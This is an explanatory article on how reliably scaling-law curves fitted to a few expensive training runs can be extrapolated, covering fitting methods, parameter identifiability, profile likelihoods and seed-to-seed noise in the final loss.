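# Drawing Conclusions from Curve Fits on a Handful of Expensive Training Runs

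## What is being fitted, and to how few runs?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, as a function of the model's size, the amount of training data or the computation spent on training. To get one, researchers train several models at different scales and fit a curve to their losses. They then use the curve to predict the loss at a scale where they have not yet trained a model. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes how such curves shape architecture decisions and the division of computing budgets in the development of the largest models. The weakness of these curves is the small number of runs they are fitted to. A run is one complete training of one model with fixed settings, and it yields one final loss. Large runs are expensive, so a typical curve is fitted to a few dozen of them, and some are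 fitted to four or five.

### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, measured in nats, is the average over many positions of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better, since a loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5 percent for the right token, and a loss of 2 nats to about 14 percent.

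Three quantities describe the scale of a run: the number of parameters N (the adjustable weights of the network), the number of training tokens D, and the compute C, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training. A simple approximation ties them together:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, each of the N parameters takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about 6N. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this approximation with a detailed count in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and the two agreed to within 10 percent for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters.

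Because C depends on the product of N and D, it grows quickly when both increase. *LinMix* (2026), a study of training-data mixtures, reports that its own runs took 0.2 GPU-hours for 30 million parameters and 1 billion tokens, 233 GPU-hours for 1 billion parameters and 32 billion tokens, and about 1,700 GPU-hours for 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens. From the first to the second, N times D grows about 1,070-fold and GPU-hours about 1,170-fold.

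Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a training run from its number of operations. They divide that number by the chip's peak speed times the fraction of that speed the training achieves, convert the result to hours, and multiply by the hourly price. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. At a quarter of peak speed and $2 an hour, both within the ranges they assume, that is about 660,000 GPU-hours, or $1.3 million. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its open 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips from the start of training to the final evaluation, or $2.75 million at the same price. Spending at the frontier is far larger. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024,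 out of roughly $5 billion spent on research and development compute.

Nobody repeats a run that expensive ten times to measure how much the result varies. Hoffmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that training the largest models is typically feasible only once, which is why researchers fit curves to small runs. Small runs can also use a lot of compute in total. According to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), the runs behind a 2025 fit known as Step-Law used nearly a million GPU-hours.

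### Three formulas

The simplest scaling law is the pure power law. Write x for whichever quantity varies, N, D or C:

L = A x^(-a)

The exponent a sets how fast the loss falls with scale. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − a log x, a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.076 for model size N, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. That value comes from 2020 models and is out of date, but the arithmetic is the same for any exponent. Because every doubling cuts the loss by the same proportion, the loss in the formula approaches zero as scale grows. The real loss must level off above zero, because text is not perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of flattening in their data, though they noted that it had to come eventually.

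Adding a constant repairs this:

L = E + A x^(-a)

The constant E is the loss that no increase in scale removes. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted this form to models of images, video and mathematics. They interpreted E as an estimate of the data's entropy, or built-in unpredictability, and the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

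The exponent now governs only the reducible part of the loss, which can be a small fraction of the total. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, their fit has a floor of 3.12 and an exponent of 0.24. By that formula, going from 1 million to 100 million parameters cuts the reducible loss to a third, but the total loss only falls from 3.22 to 3.15. For language, they could not obtain a meaningful floor, even with data from the largest models of the day.

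The third formula lets model size and data vary separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues introduced this formula in the study that produced the Chinchilla model. The first term is again the floor, the second is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though researchers who later replicated the fit disputed them. With these values, the three terms for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16. The floor makes up 87 percent of the predicted loss, even though no run comes close to it. Mlodozeniec and Frei call the formula arguably the most popular form for such fits.

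### Choosing the best curve

A residual is the gap between the loss a run reached and the loss the formula gives for that run. Fitting means choosing the parameters that make the residuals small, and the result depends on how one adds them up. Least squares, the classical choice, minimises the sum of their squares. A residual ten times as large then counts a hundred times as much, so one bad run has a large influence on the fit.

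The usual alternative has two changes. It works with log residuals, the difference between the logarithm of the predicted loss and the logarithm of the observed one, so that a 1 percent miss counts the same at any loss. And it replaces the square with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones:

Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, otherwise δ(|z| − δ/2)

Hoffmann and colleagues set δ to 0.001, a miss of about 0.1 percent. A run that misses by 1 percent then counts 19 times as much as one that misses by 0.1 percent, compared with 100 times under least squares. They reported that a larger δ made the curve follow the low-compute runs too closely and predict the larger runs badly. This combination is now the most common choice, according to Mlodozeniec and Frei, but ordinary least squares is still used. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*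 (2026) fitted the two-variable law to the same runs with both methods. The Huber method did somewhat better on one set of held-out runs (an average error of 9.0 against 10.6, in units of 10^-5) and about equally well on another (9.8 against 9.9).

Only a pure power law becomes a straight line when you take logarithms. If the curve has a floor, a computer has to search for the best parameters numerically, and the search can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started the search from 4,500 different points and kept the best result. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law papers by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), reports that many researchers take logarithms and fit a line anyway, and advises against it because the transformation changes the distribution of the errors.

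*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account, recommends checking whether the residuals from a fit scatter like noise or follow a pattern. If the curve sits above the small and large runs and below the middle ones, the formula probably has the wrong shape. You can see that sort of pattern in thirty residuals, but looking for it in five is mostly guesswork.

### Four kinds of conclusion

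People use these curves for four rather different purposes, and evidence that is good enough for one can be nearly worthless for another.

Most of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed fit a law that predicts performance directly, so that it can forecast the loss of a larger model. *Universal scaling law* (2026), for example, used runs of 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters to forecast the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5 percent throughout its training. Two fits with different floors and exponents are equally useful for forecasting if they agree at the target, so a forecast does not need the true parameters. It does need to be checked against a larger run left out of the fit, and the check tests the extrapolation only up to the size of that run. In this example, the target was 1.7 times the size of the largest fitted model. With Kaplan and colleagues' old exponent, that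 increase in size would lower the loss by about 4 percent, so an error of 0.5 percent is small but not negligible compared with that change.

A claim about the exponent itself requires much more. Exponents interest theorists because a theory can try to derive them. For example, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of the length of the preceding context. But an error in the floor distorts the exponent, as *From Approximation to Emergence* warns. In the 8-by-8 image example, the reducible loss of the 1-million-parameter model is about 0.10. Shifting the floor by 0.05, less than 2 percent of its value, changes that reducible loss by half. Anyone who wants to report an exponent as a finding therefore needs runs over a range wide enough to show the curve bending towards its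 floor.

The best split of compute between model size and data comes out of the two-variable law by calculus. With C fixed, D equals C/(6N), so every extra parameter costs tokens. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which gives

best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and best D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

The optimal split of compute between parameters N and training tokens D doesn't depend on the loss floor E, so a researcher who only wants the split doesn't in principle need to know E. In practice, an error in E during the fit also causes errors in α and β. The runs do have to vary N and D independently. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, and the N and D terms are hard to separate.

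Two fits with the same exponents can lead to different recommendations. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) obtained 0.50 for both N and D, much as Hoffmann and colleagues had for ordinary language models, yet it recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much training data for the same compute, because the constants in front of the power laws differ. When the only goal is to decide how to split compute between N and D, Li and colleagues often prefer to fit the best N directly against C, because that fit has fewer parameters to estimate.

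Ranking two methods means fitting a curve to each and comparing the curves. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) did this for several architectures, and dropped the floor from the formula to make the coefficients easier to compare. But if two architectures have different floors, that difference will show up in their exponents instead. A ranking can still be right when the fits have errors that would make a forecast wrong, provided that both curves share those errors. The gap between the methods also needs to be larger than the variation between repeated runs, and both methods need to be tuned equally carefully.

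### How few runs are usual

Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, many do not say how many data points each law was fitted to. Among those that do, the counts range from 4 to several hundred and most are below 50, though the survey's tables include a few outside that range, one as low as 3 and one at 2,800. The models were mostly small, and only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model beyond 2 billion parameters. Most of the surveyed work predates 2025, but as late as October 2026 Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote that the datasets often hold only a few dozen points.

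The number of data points in a fit can be larger or smaller than the number of training runs. In one analysis, Hoffmann and colleagues took the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute from the training curves of far fewer runs. Points from the same run share their initial weights and data order, so they are not independent evidence. One plotted point can also be the best of many runs with different hyperparameters (settings, such as learning rate, that researchers choose before training). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found no visible law with 4 hyperparameter settings per scale and an accurate one only with 256, which means 1,280 runs for five points.

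The statistics depend on the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent runs minus the number of fitted parameters. Three runs are usually enough to determine a three-parameter curve exactly. The curve then passes through all three points, so every residual is zero whether or not the curve describes the true relationship. Testing the curve requires at least a fourth run.

Real studies sit close to that limit. Prato and colleagues (2021), whose paper is in the survey, fitted a three-parameter curve, a power law plus a floor, to image-classification error from five runs. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) also used five models of different sizes, but fitted a single-term law without a floor, which saves one parameter but assumes that the floor does not matter. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) ran 1,648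 fits, each with three parameters and seven points. All of them converged, but convergence shows little more than that the software found an answer.

| Study | Formula | Parameters | Runs per fit | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prato and colleagues | power law with floor | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* | pure power law | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* | power law with floor | 3 | 7 | 4 |
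| Henighan and colleagues | power law with floor | 3 | 6 to 10 | 3 to 7 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | two-variable law | 5 | 200 to 450 | 195 to 445 |

In the first row, fitting a three-parameter curve to five runs leaves two degrees of freedom. These provide the only evidence about both how noisy the runs are and whether the formula has the right shape. They are too few to estimate even the noise well. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent confidence interval for their standard deviation, based on two degrees of freedom, runs from about half the estimated value to about six times it. Fitting the two-variable law to five runs would leave no degrees of freedom.

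## Why can very different parameters fit the same runs equally well?

Suppose four models have relative sizes x = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and their losses follow L = 1.8 + x^(-0.35) exactly. A researcher who sees only the four losses could also fit them closely with L = 1.595 + 1.2 x^(-0.271), which has a much lower floor and a smaller exponent.

| Relative size x | 1.8 + x^(-0.35) | 1.595 + 1.2 x^(-0.271) | Gap |
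|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 2.795 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2.585 | 2.589 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 2.416 | 2.419 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 2.283 | 2.278 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 2.179 | 2.161 | 0.018 |
| 64 | 2.033 | 1.984 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 1.889 | 1.780 | 0.110 |
| without limit | 1.800 | 1.595 | 0.205 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.005 at the four runs, or 0.2 percent of the loss. At x = 1,000 the gap is 22 times as large. The gap looks even larger when measured by the scale needed to reach a given loss. The curve with exponent 0.35 reaches a loss of 1.89 at x = 1,000, while the curve with exponent 0.271 does so at about x = 180. The 0.35 curve cannot reach a loss of 1.78 at any size, because its floor is 1.8.

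Whether 0.005 is a small gap depends on how much the loss varies between repeats of the same run with different random seeds. These four runs easily rule out the 0.271 curve if the standard deviation across repeats is 0.001, but not if it is 0.005.

### What perfect data would settle

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* draws this distinction for models in the life sciences, and it applies directly to scaling laws. Practical identifiability requires structural identifiability, as *Structural and practical identifiability analysis in bioengineering* points out, but a structurally identifiable parameter may not be practically identifiable.

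A power law with a floor passes the structural test. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, prove that three noise-free runs at evenly spaced log sizes are enough to recover all three parameters. Subtracting each loss from the one before it cancels the floor. If the size doubles each time, each drop in loss is 2^(-a) times the previous drop, so the ratio of successive drops gives the exponent. In the example, the loss drops by 0.2154 from size 1 to size 2 and by 0.1690 from size 2 to size 4. Their ratio is 0.7846, or 2^(-0.35), so a is 0.35. The coefficient A and the floor then follow by substitution.

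If the loss of the size-2 run were 0.005 higher, the drops would be 0.2104 and 0.1740, and the same recipe would give an exponent of 0.27 and a floor of 1.58. An error of 0.2 percent in one loss would thus move the floor by 0.22. Wider spacing reduces this sensitivity a lot. Zhao and Ren show that, for closely spaced sizes, the variance of this estimate of the exponent grows as the inverse fourth power of the log step, so halving the step makes the standard error about four times as large.

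### How changes in the parameters cancel

The Jacobian of a fit is a table of derivatives with one row per run and one column per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which a predicted loss changes when one parameter changes. For L = E + A x^(-a), the three columns are 1, x^(-a) and −A x^(-a) ln x. At the 0.35 curve they are:

| x | Change per unit of E | Change per unit of A | Change per unit of a |
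|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.785 | −0.544 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.616 | −0.853 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.483 | −1.004 |

Lowering the floor E by 0.1 lowers all four predictions by 0.1. Raising A by 0.098 restores nearly all of that at x = 1 but only 0.047 of it at x = 8. Lowering the exponent by 0.049 changes nothing at x = 1 and adds 0.049 at x = 8. Together, the three changes shift each of the four predictions by at most 0.004. At x = 1,000, they lower the prediction by about 0.06, because the changes to A and the exponent offset only part of the drop in E.

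The matrix J^T J, where J is the Jacobian, measures how well such cancellations work. For a small change v in the parameters, the squared changes in the four predictions add up to v^T J^T J v. The eigenvectors of J^T J are independent directions in parameter space, and a larger eigenvalue means that moving in that direction changes the predictions more. Here the eigenvalues are about 7.5, 0.72 and 0.0015. The smallest belongs to the combination just described, in which E falls while A rises and the exponent falls. For a given total squared change in the predictions, the distance the parameters can move is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, as *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology* explains. The parameters can therefore move about 70 times as far in the direction with the smallest eigenvalue as in the direction with the largest.

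Researchers in systems biology call a direction stiff if moving the parameters along it worsens the fit a lot, and sloppy if the fit barely changes. A model is sloppy if its eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) sets the threshold at a factor of a million and treats anything up to a thousand as not sloppy. The four-run example, with a factor of 5,000, falls in between. The factor also depends on the units of the parameters, so the label matters less than which combination of parameters the runs constrain weakly.

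Power laws are likely to have this problem. With u = ln x, the term x^(-a) becomes e^(-au), a decaying exponential. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (2007) lists sums of exponentials among its sloppy examples, whereas fitting a plane to data, a typical linear regression, is not sloppy. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "sloppy" to scaling laws, where training every run at the same tokens-per-parameter ratio also makes the N and D terms hard to separate.

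### The floor in real fits

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the floor the hardest parameter to identify, because estimating it requires runs in which every resource is large at once, and those are the most expensive runs to train.

Leaving out the floor does not reliably solve this problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, an open family from 2023, with and without a floor. The exponents differed by a factor of nearly two, and the mean squared error was almost ten times larger without the floor. This is evidence against a floor of zero, but it does not determine the floor's value. In the four-run example, a power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.098 passes within 0.017 of every run, but it predicts a loss of 1.41 at x = 1,000, where the true value is 1.89.

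The floor also depends on the rest of the formula. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual two-variable law with a version that raises the sum of the N and D terms to a fitted power. When both were fitted to the same 302 runs from the existing Farseer collection, the floor was 0.45 with the usual law and 0.03 with the new version. None of the runs reach the scale where the loss levels off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it splits between a slowly falling term and a constant. The paper doesn't treat the 0.03 as evidence that text is almost entirely predictable.

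Their error estimates give little warning of this because they only measure how much the floor varies between subsets of the runs, and it can change far more when the formula or the range of runs changes. Across five refits on different subsets, the floor had a standard deviation of only 0.01 under the usual law and 0.02 under the new one. When Videau and colleagues fitted the usual law to only the low-compute edges of the Farseer grid, the floor rose from 0.45 to 0.59. On their own grid it rose from 1.75 to 2.16, again with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

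### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood shows how far a single parameter can move before the fit gets noticeably worse. To profile the floor, we fix E at each of a range of values, refit A and the exponent each time, and plot the fitting error against E. *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* calls a parameter structurally unidentifiable if its profile is flat, and practically unidentifiable if the profile curves only slightly. A profile that is flat on just one side also indicates practical unidentifiability, according to *Efficient data collection for establishing practical identifiability via active learning*.

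For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the 95 percent interval contains every floor whose sum of squared residuals exceeds the minimum by less than 3.84σ². The number 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A joint region for several parameters uses one degree of freedom per parameter, so its threshold is larger. *Akt phosphorylates insulin receptor substrate to limit PI3K-mediated PIP3 synthesis*, a cell-biology study that relies on the method, gives both thresholds.

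In the four-run example with σ = 0.005, the interval for the floor runs from about 1.58 to 1.94. The corresponding exponents run from 0.27 to 0.43, and the corresponding predictions at x = 1,000 run from 1.77 to 1.98. The profile is lopsided, since raising the floor by 0.2 increases the fitting error about three times as much as lowering it by 0.2. The eigenvalues don't capture this asymmetry because they describe the valley of good fits as straight and symmetric. With σ = 0.02, which is less than 1 percent of the loss, the interval for the floor extends down to zero.

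### Searching for every good fit

A profile still relies on a local search to refit the other parameters, so it can miss the best solution. Mlodozeniec and Frei remove this risk with branch and bound, a classical method that rules out whole regions of parameter space at once.

Their version starts with a change of variables. For each run, let s be the logarithm of its size relative to the smallest run. Let K be the reducible loss that the formula gives for the smallest run, and let r = e^(-a). The law becomes

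L = E + K r^s

Raising E, K or r can now never lower the predicted loss for any run. So in a box in parameter space, meaning a range for each of the three, the lowest corner gives the lowest prediction for every run and the highest corner gives the highest. If a run's measured loss lies outside these two predictions, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer one. In the four-run example, a box with E between 1.0 and 1.1 and K between 1.0 and 1.2 predicts at most 2.3 at x = 1. The loss there is 2.8, so every curve in the box misses it by at least 0.5. Combining these minimum misses over all the runs gives a lower bound on the fitting error anywhere in the box.

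The algorithm tracks the best fit so far and discards any box whose lower bound on error is higher than that fit's error. It then cuts the most promising remaining box in half and repeats. It stops when the best fit's error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes. No fit in the search region can then beat it by more than that tolerance. A variant finds the highest and lowest predictions at a target scale among all fits whose error is almost as small as the best one's.

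Mlodozeniec and Frei used the certified minimum to check the standard procedure on four published sets of runs, two of which consist of losses that others had read off published plots. With 3,125 starting points for the search, close to the number Hoffmann and colleagues used, the standard fit's error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. More starting points usually lowered the error, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a lower error than 3,125.

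They then looked for other curves that fit each set at least as well as the standard fit, and compared the most optimistic with the most pessimistic. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, with 20 tokens per parameter, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. They found these extreme curves by local search because they didn't have enough compute to certify the ranges for a five-parameter law. A complete search could only widen the ranges.

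For a three-parameter law, they were able to certify the whole range using ten synthetic data points. Two curves whose fitting errors were within 1 percent of the minimum differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss, again at 300 times the largest scale in the data.

### How much of this ambiguity is real?

These factors correspond to small differences in loss. Multiplying the compute of the largest Chinchilla run in this analysis by 300 gives 9 × 10^23 operations. From there, under the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published, 14 times more compute lowers the predicted loss by about 4 percent, and 146 times more lowers it by about 6 percent. Errors this small may be tolerable in a forecast of loss, but the corresponding errors in compute may ruin a plan for buying it.

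Which parameters count as fitting equally well also depends on how much error above the minimum we allow. With n runs, p parameters and noise variance σ², the smallest sum of squared residuals is typically about (n − p)σ². A 95 percent interval for one parameter then allows fits whose sum of squared residuals exceeds the minimum by a fraction of about 3.84/(n − p).

| Runs | n | p | Allowed excess, one parameter | Allowed excess, all parameters jointly |
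|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's DCLM models | 149 | 5 | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Marin's Delphi models | 81 | 5 | 5.1% | 15% |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 5 | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 5 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Synthetic example | 10 | 3 | 55% | 112% |

These percentages assume least squares and independent, normally distributed errors. Under the Huber loss that Mlodozeniec and Frei used, they are about half as large when the errors suit the loss's linear part. Even then, a 1 percent tolerance is stricter than the 95 percent region in every row. With ten points it is far stricter, so a range based on it excludes many curves consistent with the noise.

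For at least one of the four real sets, the tolerance was instead too loose. The tolerance for these sets was the error that the standard fit reached, and a fit with an error 180 percent above the minimum is far outside any 95 percent region in the table. A range based on such a fit includes curves that are inconsistent with the runs. The factors from 14 to 146 therefore combine poor optimisation with true ambiguity, as Mlodozeniec and Frei acknowledge, and do not measure statistical uncertainty. The analysis also treats each loss as exact, although another seed would have given a somewhat different loss and a different set of good fits.

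The synthetic case has a different weakness because the fitted formula is wrong. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated the data from two power laws joined at a bend, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33 and no floor, then fitted a single power law with a floor. They designed the case so that several curves would fit about equally well. But their best reported fit misses by about 6 percent on average, and they added only 2 percent noise. A check of the residuals would have revealed the mismatch. At 300 times the training range, the near-optimal fits predict losses between 0.12 and 0.24, while the formula that generated the data gives about 0.045, which is outside the certified range. Listing every good fit of one formula can therefore miss the correct answer if the formula is wrong.

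One of the four real sets also provides a test against an actual large run. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the Delphi team registered a forecast in advance and predicted the final loss of its largest run to within 0.2 percent, from runs that used 300 times less compute. This result is compatible with other curves fitting the small runs about as well, but it suggests that a careful fit can do much better than the extremes of the range. A single success could also be luck.

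### How much does prior knowledge of the exponent help?

Researchers usually have some idea of the exponent from earlier fits. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted loss against training data separately for each model size in the Chinchilla runs. Apart from a few outliers, the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. When Videau and colleagues fitted the usual two-variable law to their main grids, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.27 to 0.52 and the exponent for data from 0.24 to 0.36.

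Restricting the exponent to a range as wide as 0.3 to 0.6 adds little. In the four-run example with σ = 0.005, the runs alone already limit it to between 0.27 and 0.43, so the restriction removes only the low end. The range of predictions at x = 1,000 narrows by about a quarter, from 1.77–1.98 to 1.82–1.98.

Knowing the exponent exactly would help far more. The standard error of the prediction at x = 1,000 would fall from 10.7σ to 1.7σ, because the parameters could no longer shift together in the one way that the runs barely constrain. But an exponent borrowed from a different architecture or dataset may be wrong. If the true exponent is 0.35 and the researcher fixes it at 0.40, the refitted curve still passes within 0.004 of all four runs, but its prediction at x = 1,000 rises from 1.89 to 1.95.

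Mlodozeniec and Frei searched beyond the exponents familiar from earlier work. The standard procedure starts from exponents between 0 and 2, and their certified search on the synthetic data allowed values from 0 to 0.71. Narrower limits would shrink their ranges by an amount that depends on the exponents of the extreme curves.

### What the runs do determine

Predictions within the range of the runs are still precise. In the four-run example, the standard error of the fitted curve at x = 3 is 0.8σ, smaller than the noise in a single run. It grows to 2.2σ at x = 16 and 5.2σ at x = 64, and the standard error of the floor is 17.4σ. The runs also determine the total improvement across their range well. Both curves in the opening table fall by 0.517 between x = 1 and x = 8, although their floors differ by 0.2.

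*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) likewise describes how uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the runs, and how estimating the floor widens it further. In the four-run example, nearly all of the widening comes from estimating the floor. If the floor were known exactly, the standard error at x = 1,000 would be about 0.5σ instead of 10.7σ.

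*Sloppiness, robustness, and evolvability in systems biology* (2008) argues that a model can give useful predictions while its individual parameters remain very uncertain. This works when a prediction depends mainly on the stiff combinations of parameters, as predictions inside the range of the runs do. The best ratio of training data to model size can also be estimated well despite uncertain parameters, since researchers can look for the lowest loss among runs they have trained. Mlodozeniec and Frei cite a 2025 study by Schaeffer and colleagues which found that the ratio in the Chinchilla paper is fairly robust to the known problems with its fit.

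## How much would the loss change if a run were repeated?

The four runs in the example can rule out the curve with the wrong exponent at the 95 percent level only if the losses from repeats of the same run have a standard deviation below about 0.0047. Researchers who train each model once cannot tell whether their standard deviation is 0.002 or 0.01, but training once is common, mainly because of the cost. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed training, uses a single seed for every setting and lists several recent studies that do much the same.

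### Where the differences come from

The seed fixes the model's random initial weights and the order of its training text. Changing either one slightly changes the final loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the two effects separately for a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens, with five runs for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did.

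If the two effects were independent and additive, their variances would sum and the last figure would be about 0.0105. A standard deviation estimated from five runs is uncertain by about a third, so these numbers don't rule that out. But the study cites earlier work in which a small amount of instability produced most of the variation in final loss, in which case a second source of randomness would add little to the first.

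Two runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. Computer arithmetic rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. Training can amplify these differences over many thousands of steps. Experiments that change the seed include this effect too, but they can't show how much of the spread it causes.

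### Subtracting evaluation noise

Researchers measure the loss on a finite sample of text, and another sample would give a slightly different average. If the loss has standard deviation s from one text sequence to the next, the average over n sequences has a standard error of s/√n. Independent variances add, so

seed variance ≈ variance across runs − s²/n

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, separated seed noise from evaluation noise using five seeds of a 50-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens. The total standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027. Evaluation noise, over 204,800 sequences, had a standard deviation of 0.00063, and subtracting its variance from the total variance left a standard deviation of 0.00267 due to the seed.

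The correction is small here because the validation set is large. Ajroldi and colleagues' figures imply that s is about 0.29. *SPICE* evaluates on 4 million tokens, or about 1,000 sequences of the length they used. With the same s, its standard error would be about 0.009, more than three times the seed standard deviation.

However, the formula subtracts too much if every run is evaluated on the same validation text, as in the OpenEuroLLM study. An unusually hard sample raises all the losses together, and this shared error doesn't add to the spread between runs. One can estimate the evaluation noise to subtract by taking the difference between two runs' losses on each sequence, then dividing half the variance of those differences by n. In a scaling-law fit, the shared error shifts every loss by a similar amount, so most of it ends up in the fitted floor.

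Rounding also adds noise. *SPICE* reports losses to two decimal places, which is reasonable for a table of results but introduces an error with a standard deviation of 0.0029. A curve fitted to such figures is therefore subject to about as much additional noise as the OpenEuroLLM seeds produced.

### Measurements on language models

Other studies have measured the spread in different ways. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a very small model from five sets of initial weights with the data order fixed. It reports a perplexity, the exponential of the loss, of 13.85 with a standard deviation of 0.046, which corresponds to 0.0033 in the loss. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) varied the training text by drawing three separate pools of a billion tokens. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) studied translation models and drew five training sets at each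 of three small sizes.

| Study | Model | What changed | Runs | Standard deviation of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three-Phase Transformer* | 5.5M parameters | initial weights | 5 | 0.0033 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 50M, 6B tokens | weights and data order | 5 | 0.0027 |
| GASLoC, cited in *SPICE* | 134M | seed | 4 | at most 0.011 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300M, 200M tokens | weights and data order | 5 | 0.0082 |
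| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5B, 1B distinct tokens | training text | 3 | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |
| Bansal and colleagues | translation, 250,000 to 1M sentence pairs | training text | 5 | up to 2% of the loss |

The designs differ in too many ways for the table to show a trend with model size. Even at one size, the spread depends heavily on training settings. Ajroldi and colleagues found a spread up to three times as large at higher learning rates or smaller batches. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, the standard deviation varied 15-fold between settings. Even the largest standard deviation was small compared with the gaps of 0.02 or more between the best losses at different batch sizes, and the same batch size gave the lowest loss in all three pools.

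Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied seeds at larger sizes by measuring how much the loss falls when one averages the predictions of several seeds. This shows how strongly the seeds disagree, but it doesn't give the standard deviation of the final loss, because two models can reach exactly the same loss and still disagree about many tokens. They used three open model families, Pythia (6 to 10 seeds per size), DataDecide (three per size) and Delphi (three per size, with models up to 9.7 billion parameters). The disagreement fell by 27 to 37 percent for each tenfold increase in size. In their own small models, changing the data order as well as the initial weights raised the disagreement by only about 4 percent, which again suggests that one source of randomness produces most of the effect.

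### Runs that go wrong

Some runs end up much further from the rest than these standard deviations suggest. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers in benchmark accuracy. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

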